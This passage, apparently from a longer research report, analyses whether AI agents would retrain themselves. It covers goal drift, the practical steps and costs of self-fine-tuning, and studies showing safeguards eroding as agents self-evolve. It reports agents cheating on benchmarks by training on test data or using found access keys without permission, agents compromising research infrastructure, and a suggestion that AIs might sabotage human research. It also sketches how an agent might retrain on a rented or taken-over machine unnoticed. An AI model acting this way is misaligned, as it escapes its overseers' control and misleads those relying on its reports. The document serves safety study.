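The economist Gans (2017) had already put this case into a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. In the model, the strong can take whatever the weak possess. Anyone who switches on an AI risks losing everything if the AI has different interests, becomes stronger than they are and can use more resources than they and everyone weaker hold. Gans assumed that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain power it must switch on one whose goal is power. That specialist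 would spend everything it seized on becoming more powerful. An AI that makes paper clips would then have none, but would have some without the specialist, so it never switches the specialist on. It does switch on AIs that do research, because they have no power to take anything from it.

Salib considers both assumptions highly debatable, and the first fails for an agent that retrains itself, because no other AI is involved. Gans recognized this gap. He left open whether an AI that changes as it learns can make its later self keep its original goals, and accepted that if it can, people would face the original danger again.

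Salib tries to close the gap with a case in which everything favours the AI. The original and its successor use a single stored copy of the same objective function, the formula that scores a system during training. The successor might be a second program, or the original after retraining on new data. Even so, it may not share the original's goals, because training does not reliably produce a system that pursues the objective used to train it. Suppose training rewarded the first system for making paper clips and it learned to value bending metal. After further training under the same objective, it discovers that casting the clips in moulds is quicker and comes to value casting. The successor scores higher on the objective function, but the original valued bending and would regard its successor as a failure.

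Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it does happen. Salib describes an AI that learned to open locked chests in a virtual environment where keys were scarce and only opening chests earned a reward. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) explains that some mismatch is practically certain because a network of limited size cannot represent every possible solution, its training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before it finds the best solution available.

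The original cannot avoid this problem by copying its learned goals into the successor, because nobody knows which of its billions of weights hold them. Keeping a backup may not be enough either. On the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss such questions, Salib replied to readers who had suggested making small changes with regular checks. He wrote that a system whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones, so it would not restore the old version. He was unsure whether a system could stop just before its goals changed unless it had solved interpretability, the problem of working out what a network has learned from its weights.

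Retraining therefore carries a risk, but not necessarily one large enough to make a rational agent refuse, since such an agent can accept a gamble with good odds. Salib's metal-bender is trained with rewards for finding new strategies, and this kind of training would be expected to change its goals. The accounts agent would start from weights that already contain its goals and train briefly on a narrow set of corrected invoices, which could well leave *p* close to 1. However, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* refers to experiments in which behaviour related to alignment shifted over a fairly short series of updates.

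Partial alignment may also be enough. A successor that cares slightly less about accuracy and slightly more about speed would still get many of the invoices right. If the invoices score 0.2 under the changed successor instead of 0, the threshold for *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.33. How strong this reply is depends on the goal, and the metal-bender gets nothing from a successor that casts.

The agent can improve its odds further by fine-tuning a copy and testing it before handing anything over. Suppose the test catches nine in ten of the copies with changed goals and never rejects a good one. When it catches one, the agent deletes that copy and carries on with its score of 0.4. The expected score from retraining is then 0.8*p* + 0.36(1 − *p*), which is higher than 0.4 if *p* is above about 0.09. Salib's point about backups is much weaker here, because the unchanged original is still in charge when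 it decides whether to hand over. Such a test is hard to find, because a copy with different goals might behave well until the original had handed over its permissions.

Small updates make the risk harder to see. The agent could go from 0.4 to 0.8 in ten steps, each raising its score by about 7%. If its goals had a 98% chance of surviving each step, they would have an 82% chance of surviving all ten, and the series would be well worth taking. At 90% a step, the chance of surviving all ten is only 35%. An agent that knew it faced a 10% risk at each step would refuse even the first, since a 10% risk of losing everything outweighs a 7% gain. But it probably would not know the risk. If it compared each version only with the one before, it might find nothing alarming at any step and still finish with different goals. After each change, the agent judging the next step would also have changed.

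Maier and colleagues start from the same mismatch between training objective and result as Salib, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that a system with goals its developer did not intend may have reason to refine its own algorithms or training data to pursue those goals. Both arguments could be sound, because the mismatch can give a system goals of its own and also a reason to worry that more training would take them away.

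### Whether the fear would come before the ability

A system will hold back from improving itself only if it can recognise the risk. Salib's next premise is that AIs with this ability are much more likely to arise than AIs without it. He considers three abilities: improving oneself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor with one's own goals. These could appear in six orders. For each order, he makes a first estimate of the danger to people, then asks what would have to be true of the world for that order to be likely.

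| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | First estimate of danger | Danger if this order were likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise risk, align | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align successors | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| Improve, align, recognise risk | Improves without stopping | High | Low |
| Recognise risk, improve, align | Pauses from the start | Low | Low |
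| Recognise risk, align, improve | Pauses from the start | Low | Low |
| Align, recognise risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |
| Align, improve, recognise risk | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |

Salib expects the third order because easier abilities generally come before harder ones. To recognise the risk, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be good at advanced machine-learning research. Aligning a successor is harder still, because there are many more ways to build a capable system than to build one that is both capable and aligned. Human experience fits this ranking. Most people can follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, very few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. In 2024, GPT-4 could likewise explain the danger but was not much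 good at machine-learning research.

Salib therefore predicts that progress would level off once AIs reached roughly human ability, at least if the AIs could decide, because they would understand the danger but be unable to remove it. People would then have a reasonable chance of solving alignment first.

Most of the orders that look dangerous become reassuring in the last column because they require alignment to be easy. Salib reasons that if AIs could solve alignment before they could improve themselves, people should have solved it already. This assumes that an AI's alignment problem is about as hard as ours, which is doubtful. People have to get many vague and conflicting wishes into a network that starts with none of them, whereas an AI that retrains itself starts with a network that already has its goals and only has to preserve them. If its goal is simple and easy to check, it may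 be able to do this long before anyone can align an AI with human values.

The ranking is also less convincing for self-retraining than for self-improvement as Salib means it, which is deliberate research that goes beyond the state of the art. He also sets aside systems that have no model of their own goals. Fine-tuning a copy on old invoices is much more ordinary work, and a coding agent can do it without considering what training might do to its goals. So AI systems may well be able to retrain themselves before they can recognise that doing so might change their goals. This is the order in the first row, and the only one Salib thinks would be worrying if it were likely.

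Even an AI that could explain the danger might not act on it. People who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone have kept building it, often because they expect someone else to build it if they stop.

### Whether they could all refrain

Salib's last premise concerns that kind of race, in which each AI might prefer that none of them improved themselves but still go ahead for fear of being left behind. Salib thinks AIs could avoid such a race more easily than people can. They might show one another their code so that each could check what the others intended. Exact copies could predict one another's choices by considering their own. There would also be few AIs in this position at first, and the very first would have no others to coordinate with.

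Each of these advantages has a weakness when the AIs are language models. Showing another agent a file of weights proves little unless that agent can read intentions from it, and Salib concedes that this may be a hard interpretability problem. The number of agents would not stay small, because many of the firms that run an open-weight model can also fine-tune it. If a hundred agents each independently had a 99% chance of refraining, there would be a 63% chance that at least one went ahead.

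Once one system has changed itself, staying the same becomes a worse option for the rest. Suppose the accounts agent's owner will soon replace it with a better product, so its expected score without retraining falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The threshold for *p* then drops from 0.5 to 0.125, and the agent should accept a gamble it would have refused before. Salib observes that people tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive. He offers this as a reason for AIs to slow human progress, but it could equally give an agent that is about to become obsolete a reason to retrain itself.

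People would also keep training new models whether or not the existing ones approved. Salib suggests that a few capable AIs might prevent this, and save humanity from building something worse, by corrupting researchers' data, putting bugs into their code and damaging their hardware. This isn't very comforting, because AIs that could secretly sabotage research across the industry would already be beyond human control, and people would be relying on them to sabotage only the right projects.

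### Exact copies and goals that refer to "me"

Copying the weight file avoids most of the difficulty. With an exact copy, *p* is very close to 1, and the original doesn't need to know what its goals are to pass them on. Bostrom argued that agents able to duplicate themselves would therefore care less about the survival of any particular copy, and that the continuity of their goals would be a large part of what survival meant for them. Some risk remains, since the copies will collect different notes and memories, and a large group of them may behave in ways that none of them intends, as happens in companies and governments.

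The worry returns if an agent's goals are indexical, meaning that they refer to the agent itself. If the accounts agent wants to be the one that gets the invoices right, a copy that takes over half of them cuts its score from 0.4 to 0.2, even though the firm is no worse off. Salib thinks goals of this kind are probably the default. Rewarding a system whenever anybody in the world made a paper clip would teach it very little, so training has to reward a system for what it does itself, and the goals it learns are likely to be indexical too.

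He is right about how training works, but his conclusion doesn't quite follow. Developers usually train a large model by running many copies of it at once and using the results to adjust a single set of weights. The model's actions in training are the actions of all its copies, and the reward gives no copy a reason to prefer its own work to another's. A model trained this way might learn to count every copy's work as its own, or it might learn nothing definite about this, since the question would rarely come up.

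An agent's goal would affect how it preferred to change itself. If it only wants invoices to be correct, the most cautious method is to fine-tune a copy and test it, which lets the agent keep the unchanged original in reserve. An agent that wants to be the one who corrects the invoices would find that method the worst, because it creates a rival that may also have different goals. It might rather retrain itself in place, which avoids creating a rival but leaves no original to fall back on.

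## How a system can retrain itself on data it has found

An agent that fine-tunes a copy of itself and an agent that retrains itself in place follow the same steps. Each finds or writes data, selects the useful part and turns it into training examples. It then updates the weights, tests the result and decides whether to keep it. It can then repeat the process from the new version.

### Once round the loop

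*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a condensed log of an agent retraining another model. The agent, Claude Opus 4.5, had internet access and ten hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. Its task was to make Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, better at writing short programs.

The untrained model solved none of the first 20 problems the agent gave it. The agent searched the web for a collection of programming exercises and wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test problems. Its first training run used about 203,000 exercises and timed out after nearly six hours. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 exercises and finished a run, but the new model would not load because a configuration file was missing. After the agent fetched the file, the model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. A last run on 30,000 exercises raised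 this to 37.3%, and the agent submitted that version. The job took 9 hours and 20 minutes, and the agent's own model calls cost $4.62.

The accounts agent would find its data quickly, because the folder of corrected invoices is already on the shared drive. Choosing which invoices to train on would be harder. An invoice without corrections may have been right, or the accountant may never have looked at it, and training on unchecked invoices would teach the agent to repeat its mistakes. The agent would then turn each remaining invoice into a pair, with the invoice as the question and the accountant's final version as the answer. It would set aside a few hundred pairs for testing and train on the rest. If the new version made fewer mistakes on the test pairs, the agent would switch its harness to the new weights, and otherwise it would delete them.

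### A model that writes its own study notes

The agent in the log trained a different model. In Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), *Self-Adapting Language Models*, the model that writes the training material is also the one that learns from it. Their method, called SEAL, works like this when the aim is to learn facts from a text:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several "self-edits", each a list of statements that follow from the passage.
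2. A program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on each self-edit. If θ stands for the model's weights and SE for the self-edit, the copy's weights are θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where SFT is supervised fine-tuning.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without being able to see it.
4. The self-edit behind the best copy gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
5. The program trains the original model on the winning self-edits, so that it writes more like them, and moves on to new passages.

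The temporary copies learn facts, while the original learns how to write good study notes. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of this with 50 passages each on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights. They then tested the model on passages it had not seen.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers after one passage | Correct answers after 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
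| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the raw passage did almost nothing, so an accounts agent that fed the whole folder into a training program might gain little. Training on notes helped a good deal. The model's lead over GPT-4.1 was too small to matter with one passage but more than four points with 200.

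The second experiment used visual puzzles and a model with only a billion weights. Each self-edit specified how to vary the example puzzles and how long to train on them. After training with SEAL, 72.5% of the model's self-edits led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. But Zweiger and colleagues used only 11 puzzles for training and 8 for testing, all of which the model could solve with the right settings. With a configuration designed by people, the model solved every one.

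When Zweiger and colleagues applied one SEAL self-edit after another to the same model, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, though the model did not collapse. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, happens because new training changes some of the weights that held the old knowledge. It matters for any system that retrains itself repeatedly. For example, an agent that retrained itself every month could get steadily better at handling this year's invoices while forgetting a supplier that bills once every two years.

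The right-hand column of the table suggests a remedy. A model trained on 200 passages in a single run scored only about three points lower than when it learned each passage separately. An agent that kept its original weights and all its old data could therefore restart from those weights each time and train on the old and new data together. Each round would take more computation than the last, and the agent would have to keep a growing store of files that somebody might notice.

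SEAL also relied on people to choose the passages, supply the questions, write the training program and tell the model what kind of notes to write. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) tackles the last of these restrictions by searching over ways of writing self-edits. It defines a self-edit much more broadly, as any procedure a system can execute to make its future version better at a task. In principle this could be arbitrary code that collects data, changes the weights or rewrites the harness, but the study confines it to training data and a few settings because the full range of possibilities is too large to test.

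*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that give agents a more orderly way to run the loop. DataMaster records its attempts to find and prepare data as a branching tree, so it can return to earlier ones, and keeps a shared pool of the useful material it has found. ANDES writes new training data in response to reports on what the model still gets wrong. RSI-Dojo generates large numbers of training jobs for agents to practise on, then trains a model on records of their work. If that succeeds, the model could run the loop without an elaborate harness.

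### Knowing whether a change is an improvement

Testing is usually the hardest step. SEAL could assign rewards only because each passage came with questions and correct answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while it still had access to the passage. This might work for facts in a text, where the answers can be checked, but it would work less well for invoices. If the agent wrongly treats a certain kind of discount as taxable, it will mark its own mistake as correct, and more training will make the mistake more consistent.

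Even a good test can mislead if it is small. Suppose the agent sets aside 500 corrected invoices. The old version gets 50 of them wrong and the new version gets 40 wrong, having fixed 30 old mistakes and made 20 new ones. This 20% drop in errors could be due to chance. If the training had made no real difference, each of those 50 changes would have been as likely to be for the worse as for the better, and 30 or more would have been for the better about one time in ten. An agent that trained ten versions that were no better than the old one would have roughly a two in three chance of finding at least one that looked this good. It would then adopt that version and possibly build the next one on it.

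The test must also be broad enough. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents devise training methods to reduce faults such as deception in small models. When the agents worked to improve the score on a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other situations. The main experiments therefore used three to five tests for each fault. For each test, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that training had closed:

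closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method could not succeed by doing very well on one test and scoring zero on the rest. A further test, which the agents never saw, checked whether the improvement was real. People designed all of this, whereas an accounts agent working alone would have to build something similar and avoid the shortcut of training on the test invoices.

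AI agents sometimes cheat when asked to train a model. Rank and colleagues caught some agents training on the test questions. Others submitted a finished model they had downloaded, and some used access keys they had come across to generate training data without permission. Cheating can win a competition that someone else scores, but an agent that retrained itself this way would get a better score without getting better at its actual work.

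### Why found data matters

A model can write its own training data instead of searching for it, but rare cases can be lost this way. Suppose one invoice in a thousand is in a foreign currency, and the model writes 1,000 practice invoices in realistic proportions. There is a 37% chance that none of them will be in a foreign currency. In that case, a successor trained only on these invoices would not learn that foreign-currency invoices exist, and neither would any model trained on that successor's output.

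Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that language models degrade when each one is trained on text generated by the previous one. They fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate the training text for the next model, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first. Later models produced text that had little to do with the original, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The damage was much smaller when each generation also trained on a tenth of the original articles.

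Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the result depends on throwing the real data away. They compared replacing the data in every generation with adding the new text to everything collected so far, including the real data. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they worked out the error exactly. If each generation replaces the data, the error of the *n*th model is *n* times that of the first, so the tenth model is ten times as bad. If the data accumulate, the error is multiplied by

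1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

which is 1.55 for the tenth model and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly: they deteriorated when the data were replaced and did not when the data accumulated.

Keeping the old data prevents decay, but it doesn't teach a model anything new. New information has to come from outside the model, either in the data or through the test that selects which outputs to train on. In mathematics and programming, the test can supply it. For example, a model can write a thousand attempted proofs and train on the ones a proof checker accepts. The accounts agent has no such checker, because the rules it keeps breaking are found in the accountants' knowledge and past corrections.

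The corrected invoices are therefore valuable both because they contain knowledge the agent lacks and because some of them can serve as the test. Most of what an agent could download from the internet would not help in this way, since a leading model has probably been trained on much of it already. Private records, logs of the agent's own work that include the outcomes, and anything written after its training ended are more promising. An agent with wide permissions inside a firm comes across such data in its normal work. This makes the third premise, that the system can find data that improves it, easier to satisfy for a narrow skill than for general intelligence, since no single set of files would make the agent better at everything.

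### What a run costs

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, help produce the model's prediction. The other four help calculate how each weight contributed to the error and how to change it.

Suppose the accounts agent runs on an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, the size of the smallest model that wrote a working genome for Hintze. If the folder holds 50,000 invoices of about 1,000 tokens each and the agent goes through them twice, it trains on 100 million tokens. The run then takes

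6 × 27 billion × 100 million ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so the run takes about 11 hours on one chip. Rank and colleagues put the price of renting an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour, so the run costs about $30.

Training the same model from scratch on 36 trillion tokens, the amount that Qwen3's developers used, would take 360,000 times as much computation. A single H100 would need about 460 years, while ten thousand of them would need 17 days, at a rental cost of $10 million to $12 million.

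A system usually needs more than one fine-tuning run. The log of Claude Opus 4.5 includes three, and SEAL trained and tested a copy for every self-edit it tried. At 30 to 45 seconds each, the 500 self-edits in its two rounds would have taken four to six hours, even though each was a tiny job. If the accounts agent tried 20 full-sized variants, it would spend about $600 and use one chip for more than nine days. It could save money by first comparing the variants on a small part of the data, but the comparison would be less reliable.

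Memory may be a bigger obstacle than time. Training every weight takes about 16 bytes per weight, compared with 2 for running the model, because the program has to store the weight, the calculated change to it, a more precise copy, and running averages of recent changes. A common alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which SEAL uses, needs less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA also reduces computation by up to a third, because the program doesn't have to calculate changes to the original weights.

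| Job, for a model with 27 billion weights | Memory for the model | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Running it | 54 gigabytes | One H100 with 80 gigabytes |
| Fine-tuning every weight | About 430 gigabytes | At least six H100s |
| LoRA | Slightly more than 54 gigabytes | One H100 |
| LoRA with the original weights compressed to half a byte each | About 14 gigabytes | A gaming card with 24 gigabytes |

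All these jobs also need some working memory, which grows with the length of the examples. With LoRA, the machine that already runs the accounts agent could do the training, but it may not be able to run the agent at the same time. Running the model while training an uncompressed copy takes about 108 gigabytes, and one H100 has 80. Training a compressed copy instead would bring the total down to about 68 gigabytes, leaving only 12 for the working memory of both. If that was not enough, the agent would have to write the training program, shut down its own model for most of the night and rely on the program to start the new version in the morning. If anything went wrong, the firm would start the day without its accounts agent.

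The largest models, which are the most capable of running the loop alone, are also the hardest to retrain outside a large data centre. Fine-tuning every weight of a model with a trillion weights takes about 16 terabytes of memory, or 200 H100s. Even LoRA with compressed weights would need about seven H100s.

### Inside a laboratory, through a service, or on other machines

An AI company already has everything the loop needs in one place: weights, chips, training software, data and tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices customers pay. A $30 training run would not stand out by its cost there, and agents already start training runs as part of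 their normal duties. The barrier is permission, since an agent that can launch an experiment on a small model need not have access to the weights of the model it runs on. But permissions do not always hold. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training jobs after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

A paid fine-tuning service would require the least work from the agent, which would not have to find chips or debug a training program. It could run the whole loop through the API, including comparing the new version with the old. But the company can read the uploaded examples and refuse the job, and it keeps records of who ordered each job. The agent can also use only the models and methods the company offers.

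If the agent trains on a machine it has rented or taken over, no AI company sees the training examples or keeps the retrained model. The agent must do all the engineering itself, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with its timed-out run and missing file, and it can only retrain weights that it can download or already has. Renting requires an account and a means of payment. Taking over a machine avoids payment, but most office computers don't have enough memory, and the owner of a machine with expensive chips has a reason to check how they are being used.

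The setting also affects what self-retraining could achieve and who might notice it. In a laboratory, it could change the most capable models, but more people are in a position to notice than elsewhere. Almost nobody is watching a rented machine, but the model there would probably be weaker and the improvement narrower. An innocent case would perhaps be most likely to happen first through a fine-tuning service, because ordering a job there looks like any other purchase.

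### How well agents now train models

PostTrainBench is the clearest measure of how well agents can train a model without being told how. Each agent gets one of four small models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and has ten hours on one H100 GPU to raise the model's score on one of seven tests. The tests cover mathematics, science, programming, the use of software tools, medical advice and creative writing. The models have only been pre-trained, so they can continue a text but have had little training in following instructions.

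The best agent in the March 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. Versions fine-tuned by the models' own developers scored 51.1%. Part of the agent's gain came from teaching the models to answer in the expected format, since the untrained models scored 18.1% when shown a few worked examples. Ten hours of training raised the score about five points above that.

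On some narrow targets, agents did much better than the averages suggest. One agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on the test of tool use, where Google's own version scored 67%. Google used far more computing power, but it was building a general assistant, while the agent had only to pass one test. The accounts agent would have a similarly narrow target. Rank and colleagues also found large differences between runs. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 76% on tool use, with a standard deviation of 18 points. An agent that trained itself only once could easily get a poor result.

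Scores rose quickly, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 17.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later. All these agents are older than Claude Opus 5.5, which ran Hintze's experiments. Several of the systems described in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* have since raised scores on the benchmark by organising the agent's work better, so the March figures understate what agents can do at the end of 2026.

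Chen and colleagues gave their agents more structure and got more consistent results. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten faults in small models. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, then a separate program scored the model and posted the result for the other agents to build on. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20%. The agents had an advantage, though, because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the researchers never saw how their proposals did.

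Anthropic then tried the same approach on a model close to its best. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 to devise training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours. The best method closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That method used just over 2,000 training examples, built from simple templates or public data.

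This is strong evidence that a model can choose data that substantially changes another model, including one more capable than itself. Because the run used so few examples, it would take few resources to repeat and be easy to overlook. But Anthropic did not check whether the gains would survive the extensive reinforcement learning that models go through on other tasks, and it studied only faults that already had good tests. A monitor read every method before it ran. In the experiments on all ten faults, the monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work.

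No model in these experiments carries out the whole process of finding data and retraining itself on it. In SEAL a model changes its own weights, but people provide the texts, the test and the training program. In PostTrainBench and Anthropic's experiments, agents find data and run the training, but they train another model. There is no obvious technical reason why an agent that can fine-tune another open-weight model could not fine-tune a copy of itself, since the training program treats both as files. It would need access to its weights, enough memory to train them and a reason to do so. Another obstacle is the effect the training could have on its goals and safeguards.

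### What people still decide

At the companies that build the leading models, agents now do much of the training work, and people mostly choose what the work is for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

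Agents can also design the experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents try to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance lost by not having correct answers to train on, after about a week of work. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people chose the problem and how to score it.

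OpenAI's figures show where agents still need help. In September the company said it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Yet over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 35% of tasks of that length without help in October, up from 13% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those involving writing the code that runs finished models for users.

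Both companies describe a similar division of labour. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic says that people are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. That advantage may be shrinking. Anthropic had models propose the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. In 64% of cases, a separate model that was given the outcome of the work rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so this does not mean that the model has better judgement overall.

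An accounts agent would need much less judgement than this. Its owner has already given it the goal of a lower error rate, and it can measure that rate from the accountants' corrections. The main decision left is whether to put the new version into service. An AI company has people whose job is to make that decision, but in the accounts office the agent may have permission to make the change itself by editing a single line in the harness's settings file, which names the model to use.

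## What self-training does to goals and safeguards

Once the accounts agent has changed that line, a different model is doing the firm's invoices. It may well be better at them, but its score on the test invoices doesn't indicate whether it still has the same goal or still refuses what the old version refused.

Suppose the old version changed a supplier's bank details only after a person had confirmed them. This is a safeguard, meaning a refusal, check or limit that keeps an agent from pursuing its goal in harmful ways. Retraining could remove it without changing the goal. The new version would still work towards accurate invoices and process them faster, so an agent that judged its successor only by the invoices might count the loss as an improvement. Most of the evidence is about safeguards, because refusals are much easier to measure than goals.

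### Four routes to misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that turns out harmful even though nobody attacked the agent or deliberately gave it bad data. They tested four routes: changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it drafts, checks and combines answers).

To study changes to the weights, Shao and colleagues examined models that had already trained themselves. In Absolute-Zero, a model with 7 or 14 billion weights sets itself programming problems and learns from solving them. AgentGen, which uses a Llama model with 70 billion weights, invents planning tasks. All of these models gave fewer safe responses after self-training, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When they repeated Absolute-Zero's training for 200 steps and tested the model every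 ten, the share of safe responses fell gradually. Some of the Absolute-Zero models started with little safety training, so part of the decline may just be a growing ability to do whatever anyone asks.

SEAgent, a computer-using agent that practises on its own failures, is a clearer case of safeguards weakening after self-training. It carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites that it had avoided.

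An agent can also lose safeguards while its weights stay the same. A coding agent that used Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised what had worked over three rounds of programming tasks and kept the summaries as memory. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Another agent, in a simulated customer-service job, behaved steadily for about 50 rounds and then became unsafe quite suddenly. After it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating, it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings.

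The workflow result is the least obvious. A program spent 20 rounds searching for the arrangement of steps that scored best on programming problems, and settled on drafting three answers and choosing among them. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The choosing step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful.

When Shao and colleagues tested agents that make and adopt tools, they found carelessness more than a decline in safety. Across eight models, agents that had made a tool for a harmless task acted unsafely in a similar but riskier task 65.5% of the time on average. When agents considered adopting software with hidden malicious code, the most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that no such failures occurred before the agents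 began to evolve, but the agents had no tools to misuse at that point.

Liu and colleagues also gave 11 newer models memories in which questionable shortcuts had earned good feedback. In customer service, ten of the models then acted unsafely in 90% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 10% without the memories. The other model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never acted unsafely in customer service, sales, medicine or finance. Each percentage rests on about ten cases. Because the researchers designed the memories, the results show how easily a misleading record can sway an agent, but not how often an agent would build up such a record in ordinary work.

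Attempts to restore safety have only partly worked. Extra safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself brought its refusal rate back up to 66.9%.

### Comparing an agent with an unchanged twin

Agents vary from run to run, so a failure after an update may have nothing to do with the update. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares agents in pairs. Both agents did the same work as a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances, but only one could revise its instructions, memory or tools after each task. Neither agent's weights changed.

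On 720 safety tests, the evolving agents failed 316 times and the fixed agents never failed. This sounds decisive, but Das and colleagues had chosen tests that the fixed agents passed and then revised them in search of ones that the evolving agents would fail. The figures for all the tests they tried along the way make a fairer comparison:

| | Evolving agents | Fixed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 3,435 attempts | 1,105 (32%) | 833 (24%) |
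| Tests that only this agent of the pair failed | 514 | 242 |

Even this probably overstates the difference, since the search still targeted failures by evolving agents. The eight-point gap is still too large to be chance. But the evolving agents also completed more of the tasks in the 720 selected tests, 47.2% compared with 35.7% for the fixed agents. Many failures began as sensible responses to feedback. For example, one agent wrote a tool that hid private details only if whoever used it asked for that.

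*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to describe what such cases have in common. Two coding agents might each bypass a permission check to finish a job. One keeps no record of how it did so. The other saves the method as a reusable skill, gets a good score and uses it again, and a model later trained on its work may learn the method too. Both agents made the same mistake, but only the second agent's can shape later versions. Gong and colleagues reserve the term "evolutionary safety" for the study of effects like this, which persist across updates or pass to successors.

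Their taxonomy lists six forms the problem can take:

- **Intent drift:** the agent's working priorities move away from its intended goals.
- **Accumulating errors:** later updates build on earlier mistakes.
- **Contaminated experience:** false or misleading records enter what the agent keeps.
- **Eroding safeguards:** a reliable limit weakens while performance improves.
- **Distorted selection:** the test that chooses between updates favours bad ones.
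- **Inheritance:** a fault reaches successors or other systems.

These can overlap, as when the customer-service agent kept a misleading record and its priority shifted from helping customers to collecting ratings. The taxonomy also separates five places where changes can persist or spread: the agent's files, its weights, its tests and feedback, its hardware, and the process that produces updates. A change to the update process is the most far-reaching, because an unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it, while a weaker rule for approving skills affects every skill the agent adds afterward.

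For measurement, Gong and colleagues recommend testing successive versions with the same test in the same environment. If *r* is the measured risk, the change at update *t* is

Δ*r* = *r*(version *t* + 1) − *r*(version *t*).

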